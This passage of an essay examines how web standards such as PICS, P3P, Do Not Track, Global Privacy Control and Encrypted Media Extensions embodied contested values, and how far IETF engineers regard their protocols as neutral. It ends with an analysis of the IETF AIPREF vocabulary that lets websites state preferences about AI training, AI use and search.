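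Journalists found the ratings unusable. MSNBC began rating its news site in late 1996. Its editors had to score each story, and readers asked how reports of bombings could get a 0 for violence. MSNBC stopped in March 1997. The council then supported a plan for a separate "news" label. Its director said the label would go to "legitimate, objective news" sites and not to magazines of opinion such as Slate. In August 1997 representatives of about 25 news organisations voted almost unanimously to reject both the label and ratings for news sites. By the next day the Wall Street Journal had removed the ratings from its site.

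PICS allowed these organisations to write their own vocabulary. But a new vocabulary is of little use until filters can read it and many sites adopt it, and Microsoft's choice had given RSACi a large head start.

According to The Independent's *What's in it?*, Miller had predicted that 80 per cent of content providers would adopt PICS within two years. Phil Archer, who spent eight years at RSACi's successor, the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), doubts that even 10,000 sites ever carried its labels. Archer explains in *ICRAfail* (2009) that a filter has to treat all unlabelled sites alike. If it blocks them, it blocks most of the web, and if it allows them, it lets through most of what parents wanted to block. Few site owners saw a reason to add labels, because hardly any filters read them, and few parents saw a reason to use a filter when hardly any sites had labels. Companies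 that rated other people's sites also had little reason to adopt a common format because, as Reagle told Graham, it would have made it easier for their customers to leave.

ICRA also replaced RSACi's scales with yes-or-no descriptions, such as whether a site contained gambling, and advertised them as "neutral and objective". Critics replied that including a category for offensive language or for promoting weapons implies that these are matters of concern, and that leaving a category out is also a judgement. Archer came to agree, and ICRA dropped the phrase. ICRA had also hoped that charities and religious groups would publish ready-made filter settings for parents with different values, but very few did. The Anti-Defamation League produced one set, and an academic produced another that blocked only portrayals of smoking. Larger organisations feared being criticised when a filter bearing their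 name made a mistake.

The W3C replaced PICS with another labelling format in 2009. Neither the designers' hopes nor Lessig's fears were properly tested, because both depended on a large supply of labels, which never materialised. In an email discussion started by Lima Martinez (2011), Brian Kelly asked what people could learn from standards that had failed to take off. Dan Brickley replied that PICS may have helped to head off crude censorship laws by demonstrating a decentralised alternative, and that it grew into RDF, a widely used format for describing data. The second claim is easier to support than the first, because the Supreme Court struck down the American law.

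### P3P

Resnick and Miller had suggested that labels might describe how websites treat personal data. The W3C created a separate format for this, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), and made it a Recommendation in 2002. A site's owner published a machine-readable policy listing the data the site collected. The owner chose from fixed lists of twelve purposes, six kinds of recipient and five options for how long the site kept the data. A browser could compare the policy with the user's settings, then warn her or refuse a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise her later.

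P3P's defenders presented it as a way to inform people, to be used alongside whatever privacy laws a country had. It set no minimum standard, so a company that sold everything it knew about its visitors could publish a valid policy as long as it disclosed the sales. Privacy advocates at the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters called it "Pretty Poor Privacy" in 2000 and argued that disclosure was no substitute for enforceable rights.

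The standard vocabulary also left out details that users might want, such as how many days a site kept their data. One of the five answers about retention meant, roughly, "according to our business practices", so a site that deleted its records after two weeks could give the same answer as one that kept them for ten years. To tell the two apart, users had to read the written privacy policies, which P3P was supposed to save them from doing.

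Companies also complained about the vocabulary, and some evaded it. From 2001 Internet Explorer relied on a shortened policy made up of codes, and by default it blocked many cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, that sent no codes or unacceptable ones. But it ignored codes it didn't recognise, so when Google sent an English sentence stating that this was not a P3P policy, the browser accepted its cookies. When Microsoft protested in 2012, Google answered that it was impractical to comply while offering modern features such as signing in to other sites with a Google account. Facebook, which sent a similar sentence, said the standard was out of date.

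They may have been right about the vocabulary's limits, but their workaround overrode a setting meant to protect users, most of whom would never see the sentence. Many smaller sites also sent inaccurate codes. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Lorrie Cranor, who had led the group that wrote P3P, examined the shortened policies of 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176, about a third.

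Reagle expected P3P to do better than PICS, because a site that wanted a user's data would have a reason to explain itself. Internet Explorer gave sites a reason to send a P3P policy, but nobody checked whether the policy was true. The W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track reduced the vocabulary to a single question, whether the user allowed tracking. A browser could send `DNT: 1` with each page request to refuse tracking, or `DNT: 0` to allow it. If it sent neither, the user had expressed no preference. The W3C group that began work on the signal in 2011 let site operators decide how to interpret a missing signal, unless a law required otherwise. The AIPREF draft treats an unstated preference in much the same way.

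The group did take a position on who could set a user's preference. Its specification came to require that a browser send a preference only when the user had deliberately chosen it. Advertising companies could tolerate a signal that a small minority turned on, but they were much less willing to accept one from everyone who had installed a popular browser.

In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on the Do Not Track signal by default. It later moved the setting into the "express settings" that people could accept when they first set up Windows 8. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification and a founder of the Apache web server project, responded with a patch to Apache's standard configuration that deleted the signal from every request sent by Internet Explorer 10. He argued that the signal protected nobody unless websites believed that a real person had chosen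 it.

He had a point about advertisers, who were looking for a reason to ignore the signal. Their main American trade body soon told its members that they didn't have to honour a signal that was on by default. But the patch also deleted the signals of people who had read the setting and wanted it on, because the server couldn't distinguish their signals from anyone else's. Other Apache developers disabled the patch in October 2012.

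Neither default was neutral in its effect. Most users never change such a setting, so leaving it "unset" helped companies that tracked people, compared with having the signal on from the start. A browser could instead have asked each new user to choose between two buttons, with neither selected in advance. Advertisers might not have liked the result, but they would have had less reason to doubt the answer, and choosing would have taken each user a few seconds.

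Microsoft's decision to turn on Do Not Track by default was only one of the W3C working group's problems. Its members also argued for years about what counted as tracking and what a company had to stop doing when it received the signal. The advertisers' trade body quit the group in 2013. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019, saying that too few companies had adopted the specification to justify more work.

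Global Privacy Control, which a coalition of publishers, browser makers and campaigners launched in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1`, and there is no value for consent. The signal covers less than Do Not Track did, because it opts users out of having their data sold or shared but not out of a company collecting data for its own purposes. More importantly, ignoring it can be illegal. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of, among other things, failing to honour the signal. By the start of 2026 a dozen US states required companies covered by their privacy laws to respect such opt-out signals. A California law also requires browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027. In most other states, a company can still ignore the signal without penalty.

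Legislators have also faced the question that divided Fielding and Microsoft, which was whether a default setting can express a user's choice. Colorado's rules do not accept a signal that is on by default in a browser that comes with the device. But if someone installs a browser marketed as a way to opt out, the rules count that as a choice, even if she never opens the settings. People can dispute this compromise about whose inaction should count, but a website in Colorado can't settle the matter by deleting the header.

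### Encrypted Media Extensions

Companies had good reasons to adopt the fourth standard, Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). Film studios generally license their films only to streaming services that use copy protection, known as digital rights management (DRM). For years viewers had to install a plug-in, such as Adobe's Flash or Microsoft's Silverlight, to watch protected films in a browser. In 2012 engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed EME as a standard way for web pages to use DRM through the browser itself.

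When a viewer presses play, the page receives an encrypted film. A script on the page checks which protection systems the browser supports, and a closed component called a content decryption module generates a key request. The script forwards this request to the streaming company's licence server and passes the reply back to the module, which decrypts the film. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) standardises the messages between the script and the browser, but not the module, which companies such as Google supply. Google's version is called Widevine. The specification states that it "does not define a content protection or Digital Rights Management system".

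Berners-Lee defended the standard in February 2017. He argued that studios would insist on DRM whatever the W3C did, and that if browsers didn't support it, people would watch films in separate apps or through plug-ins. He said a browser could at least confine the DRM module and limit the data it collected about the viewer.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, was mainly worried about the law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass copy protection, with limited exceptions, even to use a film in an otherwise lawful way. A researcher who looks for security flaws in a module installed on millions of computers, or a programmer who wants to alter a film's colours for colour-blind viewers, may therefore risk a lawsuit. The EFF was prepared to stop opposing EME if W3C members signed a covenant not to use such laws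 against people who bypassed the protection for lawful purposes. Studios could still have sued anyone who infringed copyright.

The W3C refused to make the covenant a condition of the standard because its members did not agree on one. Instead, it worked on voluntary guidelines for how companies deal with researchers who report flaws. Leaving the law to legislators helped the module's owners, because the law already favoured them and EME brought the module into the browser. The EFF had a precedent for requesting a mandatory covenant, since W3C members already had to promise not to charge for patents that a web standard required.

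Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017. The EFF appealed and forced a vote of the members, the first such appeal in the W3C's history. Of the 185 members that took part, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Only the W3C's paying member organisations could vote, which excluded most viewers and security researchers. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

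Supporters compared EME with plug-ins, and it probably did make browsers safer and spare viewers some trouble. Critics compared it with EME plus a covenant. Without the covenant, researchers were left exposed, and small browser makers had no protection if they built their own way around a module they couldn't license. The worry about licensing was realistic. In 2019 the programmer Samuel Maddock reported that Google had taken four months to answer his request to use Widevine in an open-source browser, and had then refused.

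### What the four cases share

Each specification left a contested decision open, and browser makers then made it. PICS endorsed no vocabulary, and Microsoft shipped one. P3P did not define acceptable privacy, so Microsoft defined it through Internet Explorer's cookie settings. The Do Not Track group left the design of the settings to browser makers, and Microsoft turned the signal on by default. EME specified no copy protection system, and Google, Microsoft and Apple supplied their own. Users could in theory choose otherwise, but most kept what came with the browser. A specification with neutral content may therefore give a good deal of power to whoever ships the software.

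The critics wanted different remedies, and a more carefully worded specification would have satisfied few of them. Lessig wanted a narrower tool that would be hard to use for anything except keeping children from sexual material. P3P's opponents wanted binding rules to back its vocabulary. In the Do Not Track dispute, Microsoft and Fielding disagreed about a default. The EFF wanted a legal promise attached to EME and did not object to the wording of its messages.

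The cases also differ in whether the people who had to act on the standard wanted it to work. Site owners gained little from labelling their pages, and advertisers stood to lose money by obeying Do Not Track, so both standards failed despite years of effort. Streaming companies needed EME and adopted it, and an existing law deterred tampering with the modules. Global Privacy Control would probably have failed like Do Not Track if it had depended on advertisers' goodwill, but several states required them to obey it.

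## Do internet engineers regard their protocols as neutral?

The W3C called PICS "value-neutral", but the IETF, whose working group is now writing the vocabulary for AI preferences, does not claim to be neutral. In 2004 its chair, Harald Alvestrand, wrote in *A Mission Statement for the IETF* that "the Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF." Yet many of the engineers the anthropologist Corinne Cath interviewed for *The Technology We Choose to Create* (2021) saw no place for human rights in their protocols, because they thought engineers shouldn't prescribe how other people use a network. Engineers had already expressed both attitudes in a 1999 argument about wiretapping.

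### From wiretapping to human rights

Telephone equipment makers had long built in wiretapping features, often because the law required it, and some telephone standards bodies had added such features to their standards. As telephone calls moved onto the internet, participants in an IETF working group asked about doing the same, and the leadership put the question to the whole IETF. The leadership's message, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept* (1999), asked whether another body would write the standard if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF would write it more securely. Close to 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject. At a meeting in Washington, few people spoke strongly for the features and many spoke against them, but a sizable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

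In RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) said it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Its reasons were mostly practical. Laws differ between countries, a hidden tap makes a protocol more complicated and therefore less secure, and police could already copy unencrypted traffic using existing network features. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because participants disagreed and because nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". But it warned that people will find new uses for an effective tool "no matter what its designers intended", and that designers should bear this in mind.

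Brian Carpenter co-signed this policy as chair of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that advises the IETF on the internet's long-term design. He later described it more bluntly in *IETF mission* (Carpenter, 2003), writing that the IETF may decide some subjects are inappropriate for standardisation when a clear majority of the engineers agree. On that account, the IETF refused because most of its engineers wanted it to.

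In RFC 3935, the IETF's mission statement, Alvestrand wrote that the IETF favours decentralised control and more power for users because these ideas fit its values, and that they have much to do with "the technology that we choose to create". This amounts to denying that the IETF has a neutral aim. He also wrote that a standard only tells people how to do something if they want to do it, and that the IETF doesn't police its use. Human rights advocates later quoted the passage on values, and their opponents often made the point that standards are voluntary.

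In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic governments were collecting. The IETF responded with RFC 7258. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) called on engineers to make mass monitoring much more expensive or infeasible. It defined an attack as behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement. This definition applied regardless of the attacker's motives, since a protocol can't let in a well-meaning agency and keep out a criminal who uses the same technique.

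Farrell and Tschofenig called this a technical assessment and left legal and political remedies to others. The French engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2014), in *RFC 7258*, called it excellent and "100 % political". He had a point, because although the definition is neutral about why somebody monitors traffic, it favors the people sending messages over anyone else who wants to read them.

Human rights advocates, who had a broader aim, helped set up a group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research arm, in 2014. The group's first RFC, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280; ten Oever and Cath, 2017), linked technical properties to rights, such as connectivity to freedom of expression. Ten Oever and Cath quoted the historian Janet Abbate's phrase "protocols are politics by other means", but admitted that this view would probably not win consensus at the IETF.

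In the group's revised guidelines, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620, 2024), Grover and ten Oever ask designers, for example, whether their protocol works on slow connections and whether it has "choke points" that a censor could use. They don't recommend particular answers. They suggest interviewing people whom a protocol affects and studying the software after its release, because a protocol's design alone can't reveal its full impact. They also warn that late reviews of a draft are less likely to change much.

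In RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, which the IAB published in 2020, Mark Nottingham argued that engineers who believe they are making purely technical decisions are also defining, to some degree, what is possible on the internet. If the interests of users conflict with those of companies or governments, he wrote, the IETF should favour the users. This rule is less helpful when users disagree with each other. Nottingham counts both publishers and readers as end users, so the owner of a recipe site and someone who reads an AI summary of her recipes would both qualify. He leaves each working group to decide what harms end users.

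All six documents are RFCs, but they carry very different authority:

| Document | Whose agreement it records | What it asks of working groups |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 2804, wiretapping | The IAB and the steering group, after an open debate | To leave wiretapping requirements out of standards; formally it is only "Informational" |
| RFC 3935, mission statement | The steering group, which approved the chair's text as a "Best Current Practice" after review in the IETF | To follow general principles, such as openness and technical competence |
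| RFC 7258, mass surveillance | The IETF as a whole, also as a "Best Current Practice" | To have a good answer if anyone asks how they considered mass monitoring |
| RFC 8280, human rights research | The research group | Nothing binding |
| RFC 8890, end users | The IAB | Nothing binding, though it advises them to put users first |
| RFC 9620, human rights reviews | The research group | Nothing binding |

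Engineers who ignore RFC 7258 may therefore have to justify their designs to colleagues, but no IETF rule requires them to follow the human rights guidelines. Apart from the two sentences in the mission statement, the most openly political claims are in documents that no working group has to follow.

### Five views of a protocol

The research group also recorded participants' own views. *Notes on networking standards and politics* (ten Oever, 2019) describes five positions, based on 39 interviews, mailing-list exchanges and meetings.

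Some participants hold, as Pitt did about bridges, that protocols are neutral and that politics begins when people use them. Others believe that certain protocols are political under certain conditions, so engineers should examine each one. A third group believes that any protocol may turn out to have political effects, but that the internet is too complex for anyone to predict them all. A fourth thinks the network has a logic of its own, just as widespread car use requires paved roads and car parks whatever the inventors of the car wanted. Others regard protocols as inherently political because nobody can understand them apart from the interests and institutions around them.

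Ten Oever doesn't report how many people held each view. The research group could not agree whether protocols are political in every case or only in some, and the draft expired in 2020.

In an earlier version, *On the Politics of Standards*, ten Oever, Sullivan and Andersdotter (2017) preferred looking at one standard at a time to making the "blanket statement" that standards are political. They also warned that if the IETF avoided the subject, it might make political decisions by accident, or other organisations might make them on its behalf.

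### Why human rights arguments rarely changed a protocol

Cath conducted 65 interviews and followed 14 IETF meetings between 2016 and 2020, five of them in person. As one of RFC 8280's two named authors, she had unusually good access, but also some stake in how people received the document. She describes her role as drafting text for the group rather than driving its arguments.

Cath found that engineers shared a belief she calls "protocol non-prescriptiveness", that they cannot and should not dictate how people use their protocols. Engineers and human rights advocates often used the same words for different things. The advocates wanted connectivity between people, but many engineers used the word to mean connections between machines, which they saw as good in themselves and good for business. Engineers also prized the freedom to build without asking permission, and they suspected that human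 rights would bring in a central authority. One said the subject made him think of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, with delegates rising to disagree with "the gentleman from 'Slowbovia'". According to Cath, the advocates had not proposed anything that would fundamentally hamper the freedom to build without permission.

Few RFCs adopted the human rights section that the advocates hoped for. RFC 8492, a 2019 document about passwords for encrypted connections, did include one. It gives the right to keep and bear arms as an example of a human right, and recommends the protocol as a weapon against "criminals, governments, lawyers, etc." Cath says this subverts what the advocates intended.

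Internet governance researchers Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei blame the advocates, who in their view oversimplified the relationship between technology and society. Cath puts more weight on the engineers' culture. Her interviews can't really settle this, because she started with the most active contributors to the human rights discussions and asked them whom to interview next. This probably made it harder to reach people who had glanced at the guidelines and found them useless. Human rights did get plenty of discussion, though. Morrell and Riedl (2025), in *Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force*, collected 3,377 emails containing the words "human rights", sent between 1992 and early 2025.

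The response to Snowden suggests that engineers resist values they don't know how to act on, rather than values in general. Privacy is a human right, and the IETF agreed to defend it against mass surveillance within a year of his disclosures. Engineers could treat surveillance as an attack, find out what a protocol leaked, and encrypt it. It is much less clear what a protocol designer should do about the right to take part in cultural life. Cath found that advocates struggled when a value was not something engineers could measure or test in the network.

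In his dissertation, *Wired norms* (2020), ten Oever concludes that internet governance exists to connect more networks to each other, and that it resists social or legal norms that might get in the way. He examines four conflicts over norms at the IETF, ICANN (which coordinates domain names) and RIPE (a forum for network operators). His article *Norm conflict in the governance of transnational and distributed infrastructures* (2023) uses an experiment to study how network operators resisted bringing data protection and human rights into the routing of traffic. His theory also fits the exception for surveillance, since networks can connect just as well when the traffic between them is encrypted.

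### One network under many laws

There is a better reason than habit for engineers to avoid settling policy in their standards. Suppose a telephone standard included a hidden tap, which police in one country could use only with a judge's warrant. Manufacturers would sell the same equipment in a country whose police need no warrant, and the tap would work there too. If each country wrote its own rules into its own version of the standard, calls between them might stop working. If an international body leaves the law out of the standard, each country can make its own laws and their citizens can still call each other. For similar reasons, the AI preferences draft leaves others to decide what it means when no preference is stated.

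Ten Oever and Cath report a related argument by David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, and colleagues, who want designs that let outcomes differ from place to place because rigid designs will break under pressure. They add that many human rights are not absolute, and that engineers shouldn't promise protection that technology can't deliver. Brown and colleagues reply that engineers have a legitimate set of values to build in, because all members of the United Nations have accepted those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Those governments have accepted the Declaration, but they still disagree about when the police may read somebody's messages.

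Sometimes the engineers' approach works well. A web server that withholds a page for legal reasons can send status code 451, so the reader knows why the page is missing. Servers can use the code under any country's law, whether or not the IETF approves of that law. The code also partly meets Lessig's objection to invisible filters, but only when the server's operator chooses to send it.

The IETF found it harder to leave wiretapping open, because a standard had to either include a wiretapping feature or omit it. Including one was a real option, since telephone standards bodies had already done so. Compared with that option, the IETF's refusal helped people who might be tapped unlawfully and denied police a common interface for wiretaps.

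The IETF's policy of not standardizing wiretapping didn't stop companies from building taps. In October 2004, Cisco's design for lawful interception appeared in the RFC series, with a note from the IETF's steering group that such designs were vendor-specific and not a topic for IETF standards. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy, co-wrote the document and recommended it in a 2005 mailing-list thread, *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*. This was consistent with the policy, which had encouraged companies to publish their designs so that others could look for flaws. But the IETF had left the design of taps to equipment makers and other bodies, and nobody can now find out whether an open working group would have produced a safer design.

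Encryption goes further than declining to help with wiretapping, because a protocol that encrypts everything shuts out a detective with a warrant as well as a thief. The 2000 policy conceded that engineers saw no way to allow wiretapping of people who encrypt their messages properly. Nottingham defends designing a protocol for the worst environment in which people will use it, arguing that if it can harm someone, it probably will, somewhere. This is a reasonable way to protect a dissident, but it also hinders investigators in countries with fair courts. Legislators there can't fix this merely by giving the police more legal powers; they would have to make companies weaken the encryption or hand over messages from the devices and servers at either end.

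Encryption also changes what different companies can see. Grover and ten Oever point out that QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, encrypts information that network operators could once inspect. Cath notes that when QUIC's designers considered a "spin bit", a single visible bit that lets an operator measure delays, they had to weigh users' privacy against operators' wish to monitor their networks. Google, which first developed QUIC, has less need of such a bit because it controls the software at both ends of the connection when someone uses its Chrome browser to visit one of its websites.

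## What can a website say about AI use of its content, and what can it not say?

The IETF's format for AI preferences has three categories of use. A website can allow each use, disallow it or state no preference. That makes 27 possible combinations, including no preference on all three, and recipe writers, newspapers, photographers and archives all have to choose from them, whatever they might want to tell AI companies.

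Keller and Thomson define the three categories in version 08 of the vocabulary, from September 2026. They warn that its contents, which include these definitions, don't reflect consensus.

| Label | What it covers | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| `train-ai` | Using material to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model | Training a model that people use only for other tasks, such as ranking or classification |
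| `ai-use` | Giving material to a generative AI model as input | Material that the user provides directly |
| `search` | Using material in an application whose main purpose is to direct people to it, with links and excerpts | Summaries |

A generative model produces text, images or other content. A company is training when it trains a chatbot on a recipe site's pages, the chatbot's fetching one of the site's recipes to answer a question is AI use, and a search engine's listing of the page with a link and a line of text is search.

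### Writing and reading a statement

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe two ways to attach a statement to a page. A web server can send it in a header along with the page, or the site's owner can put it in robots.txt, the file in which websites tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Suppose the owner of the recipe site wants to appear in search and nowhere else, except that she doesn't mind companies training models on her oldest recipes. Her robots.txt file could look like this:

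```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /old/ train-ai=y, ai-use=n, search=y
```

The first line applies to all crawlers, and the second lets them fetch every page. The third disallows training and AI use across the site and allows search. The fourth allows training on pages whose address begins with `/old/`. The rule with the longest matching path applies, so the fourth line replaces the third for those pages, and she has to repeat in it the answers that haven't changed.

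A crawler applies the version of robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page. If the site's owner withdraws permission a year later, the refusal applies to a company's future fetches once its crawler has read the new file, but not to copies the company already has.

The format is strict about spelling. The only valid answers are `y` and `n`, so if she writes `train-ai=no`, the result for training is "unknown", just as if she had written nothing. Labels must be in lower case, so if she writes `search=y, Train-AI=n`, software can't read the line at all, and she loses her answer about search too. The format has no way to alert her to the mistake.

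Ignoring unfamiliar entries lets old software keep working if somebody adds a fourth category. The rule is also formally even-handed, because a mistyped refusal and a mistyped permission both count as silence. But its effect depends on how companies interpret silence. If they treat it as permission, a typing mistake can turn a refusal into a permission but has no effect on a permission.

### When two statements conflict

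Suppose a photographer of rare orchids wants search engines to list her pictures and AI companies to train on them, so that image generators draw orchids correctly. She attaches `train-ai=y, search=y` to each file, but the platform that hosts them has `train-ai=n` in its robots.txt. Illyes and Thomson don't define a way to embed a preference in an image, so assume she uses somebody else's method and the AI company can read it.

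| Category | Photographer | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Allow | Disallow | Disallowed |
| Search | Allow | No answer | Allowed |
| AI use | No answer | No answer | Unknown |

The software combines preferences separately for each category. A refusal overrides a permission, a permission overrides no preference, and if there are no preferences at all, the result is unknown. The photographer could therefore opt her pictures out of training on a platform that permits it, but she can't opt them in on a platform that refuses. Keller and Thomson expect specific agreements to override the signal, so she could still sign a contract with an AI company, but few companies are likely to negotiate with an individual photographer.

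The editors could have let permission win, as robots.txt does when one rule lets a crawler fetch a page and an equally specific rule forbids it. They could also have let the creator's wishes prevail over the host's. That would suit the photographer, but software that reads robots.txt can tell only which server a statement came from, not who took the picture. When a company can't tell whose wishes it is reading, following the refusal is the cautious choice, because adding a picture to its next model is easier than removing one from a finished model. But this caution disadvantages creators who want their work used when their hosts don't.

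### What the draft leaves to others

The draft's neutrality about defaults depends partly on how it describes categories a publisher hasn't answered. A 2025 version described some of them as having "no preference". In his reply to the working group's last call, Chris Needham (2025) of the BBC objected that this could suggest the publisher didn't mind either way. The current draft uses "unknown" throughout, which makes it a little harder for a company to present silence as indifference.

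The draft also leaves companies free to ignore preferences. An earlier version listed reasons for doing so, including research, preservation, free expression and accessibility. According to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), it also gave examples, such as a museum that ignores a refusal so it can make historical web pages easier to find. Needham wanted the examples removed because he thought policymakers should decide such cases.

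The group returned to the subject in Toronto in April 2026. Supporters of the examples said that libraries and universities avoid legal risk and need reassurance that the usual public-interest exceptions still apply. An opponent replied that the group had no mandate to write exceptions. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), those present felt that the document should stay "strictly neutral", neither appearing to grant a licence nor implying that anyone had lost an existing exception. The September draft contains no examples, which makes its content more neutral but gives cautious librarians less to show their lawyers than the 2025 version did.

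One passage of the September draft is hard to reconcile with this neutrality. It states that complying with a preference about training includes passing the preference on with the model when somebody distributes it. This is a position on what compliance requires, and it would most affect developers who publish their models for download, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers would have nothing to pass on. The group hasn't decided whether to keep the passage.

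The draft's only statement about law is that preferences are "without prejudice to applicable laws", including exceptions to copyright. At the Toronto meeting, one participant proposed adding that a website's terms of use would legally prevail over its signals. Others objected that countries differ on this and that the IETF can't rank legal documents. The draft leaves each country's law unchanged, but the group can't stop a legislator or regulator from making the signal binding. That possibility influenced much of the argument over the categories.

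### How the categories changed

The Internet Architecture Board held a workshop on the subject in Washington in September 2024, with participants from AI companies, publishers, campaign groups and governments. Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) report in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (RFC 9969) that participants quickly agreed that the existing arrangements helped nobody, because each AI company had its own opt-out. They didn't settle on any categories, but they generally agreed that a complex vocabulary was unlikely to succeed.

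They also identified a limit on any vocabulary. A crawler can read a publisher's preference when it fetches a page, but a model trained on that page can't later exclude it for some users and not others. A developer who wants to respect "no military uses" or "non-commercial only" must either leave the material out or train a separate model for every combination of conditions. This is a good practical reason to leave such terms out of the vocabulary, but without them a pacifist photographer can only refuse training altogether or allow it for everyone, including militaries.

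The early drafts, based on a proposal by Open Future, placed some categories inside others. The outermost category covered nearly any computer analysis of text or data. It was first called "text and data mining", a term from EU copyright law, and the editors later renamed it "automated processing". It included search and AI training, and AI training included generative AI training. A site could refuse the outer category and still allow an inner one, as the minutes of the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025) record.

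The editors' slides for an IETF meeting in November 2025 listed one argument for such an umbrella category, that it would cover unexpected uses, and one against it, that it would have unintended consequences. Both effects come from covering uses that people haven't foreseen. Most people didn't expect AI training when they put their work online, and an umbrella category would have let them refuse it in advance. But they could also have unintentionally refused some future tool that they would have welcomed.

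AI use was even less settled. In July 2025 the editors decided to keep it despite the irreconcilable positions, but about three weeks later, on 8 August, the chairs told them to remove it because they saw no path to consensus. The chairs issued a last call on what remained in September, and it failed. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), several participants objected to the whole approach. They argued that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so refusing "AI" is a bit like refusing the programming language Python. A publisher presumably cares what a company does with an article, regardless of the tools it uses.

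At a meeting in Zürich that autumn, participants from AI developers that also run search engines proposed defining categories by what users see. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* describes a new "AI output" category, which covered anything an AI system presented to its users, and a second category for outputs that contained only verbatim excerpts and a link. Participants temporarily called the second category "Lederhosen" because they couldn't agree to call it "search", a word people use to mean very different things.

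At the next full IETF meeting, in Montreal in November, participants questioned the new scheme too, asking what would happen when one AI system passed its output to another and no human saw it. The IETF's AI-generated *Session Summary* (2025) describes the group as "back to square one". The chairs expected to drop both AI output and automated processing for the time being, and at an IETF (2026) meeting in March they reported that many of the contentious terms were gone. Two categories remained, one for producing large general-purpose models and one for search.

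Without the umbrella category, website owners could no longer express some refusals. For example, a mother who runs a family blog may not want companies to train face recognition software on her children's photographs. Software that only matches faces doesn't generate anything, so `train-ai` doesn't cover it, and neither does any other category. She can still block all crawlers from the page, but then search engines can't fetch it either.

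The narrower definition of training was a late change. In a poll at the Toronto meeting, participants strongly preferred a definition that covered AI models in general. Some feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for some other task and then uses it to generate text. By September the draft covered only generative models again. Under that draft, a model counts as generative once people use it to generate things, so the definition would then cover the company's earlier training. But the company would already have trained the model on pages whose owners had refused, and those owners would have no obvious way of finding out.

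AI use returned in 2026 after publishers pressed for it. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by November the group was close to agreeing on the definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. AI use was still contentious. In October, four large AI companies promised to support a simpler opt-out signal, which uses the same definition of training but does not cover search or AI use.

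### Search

Search companies have a strong argument for special treatment. Modern search engines use AI to interpret queries and rank pages, even when the results are only a list of links. If a refusal of AI training also covered ranking models, a site might have to leave search to stay out of chatbots. At an IETF *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) in March, one participant said that there was currently no search without AI. He doubted that companies would maintain an older system for sites that refuse AI training, and expected them to leave those sites' pages out of their indexes.

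The draft therefore lets search override the other categories. If the owner of the recipe site writes `train-ai=n, search=y`, a search company may still train a model on her recipes, as long as it uses the model and its outputs only for search. If she writes only `train-ai=n`, she still hasn't clearly refused that training, because it counts as search and she hasn't stated a preference about search.

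This arrangement probably suits most site owners, because they want visitors. It also suits companies that run search engines. They can train models on pages that the same signal bars a chatbot-only rival from training on, although they can't use those models in their own chatbots. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows this restriction. At the Toronto meeting, a participant warned that search providers might train broad models on publishers' work under the guise of search. The draft addresses this concern by restricting the models to search.

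Publishers worried more about what else "search" would include. Needham pointed out that they can't realistically leave conventional search, so they have to accept whatever the category contains. He argued that under the 2025 wording, a search company could claim that an AI-written answer with a few links "directs users" to the sources. The current draft explicitly excludes summaries, which is better for publishers than the 2025 wording. It is much worse for search companies than a category that included summaries, since they could no longer treat permission for search as permission for AI Overviews.

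The boundary is still unclear. The Zürich definition allowed only verbatim excerpts, and the blogger Nate Hake said in Montreal that he could explain that rule to other creators. In Toronto, three-quarters of those polled voted to drop "verbatim" so that a search engine could translate an excerpt or read it aloud. Excerpts must now help people judge whether a result is relevant. "Bake at 180°C for 40 minutes" does that, but someone who only needs the temperature and time would then have no need to visit the site.

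### AI use

Publishers regard AI use as the most important category. In Toronto, their representatives cited data indicating that crawling for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way of basing answers on fetched pages, was replacing ordinary search traffic and leaving small publishers with far fewer visitors. They also complained about answers that combined or misattributed their work, such as "Frankenstein recipes". Needham cited BBC research in which AI assistants introduced errors and biases that weren't in the original articles.

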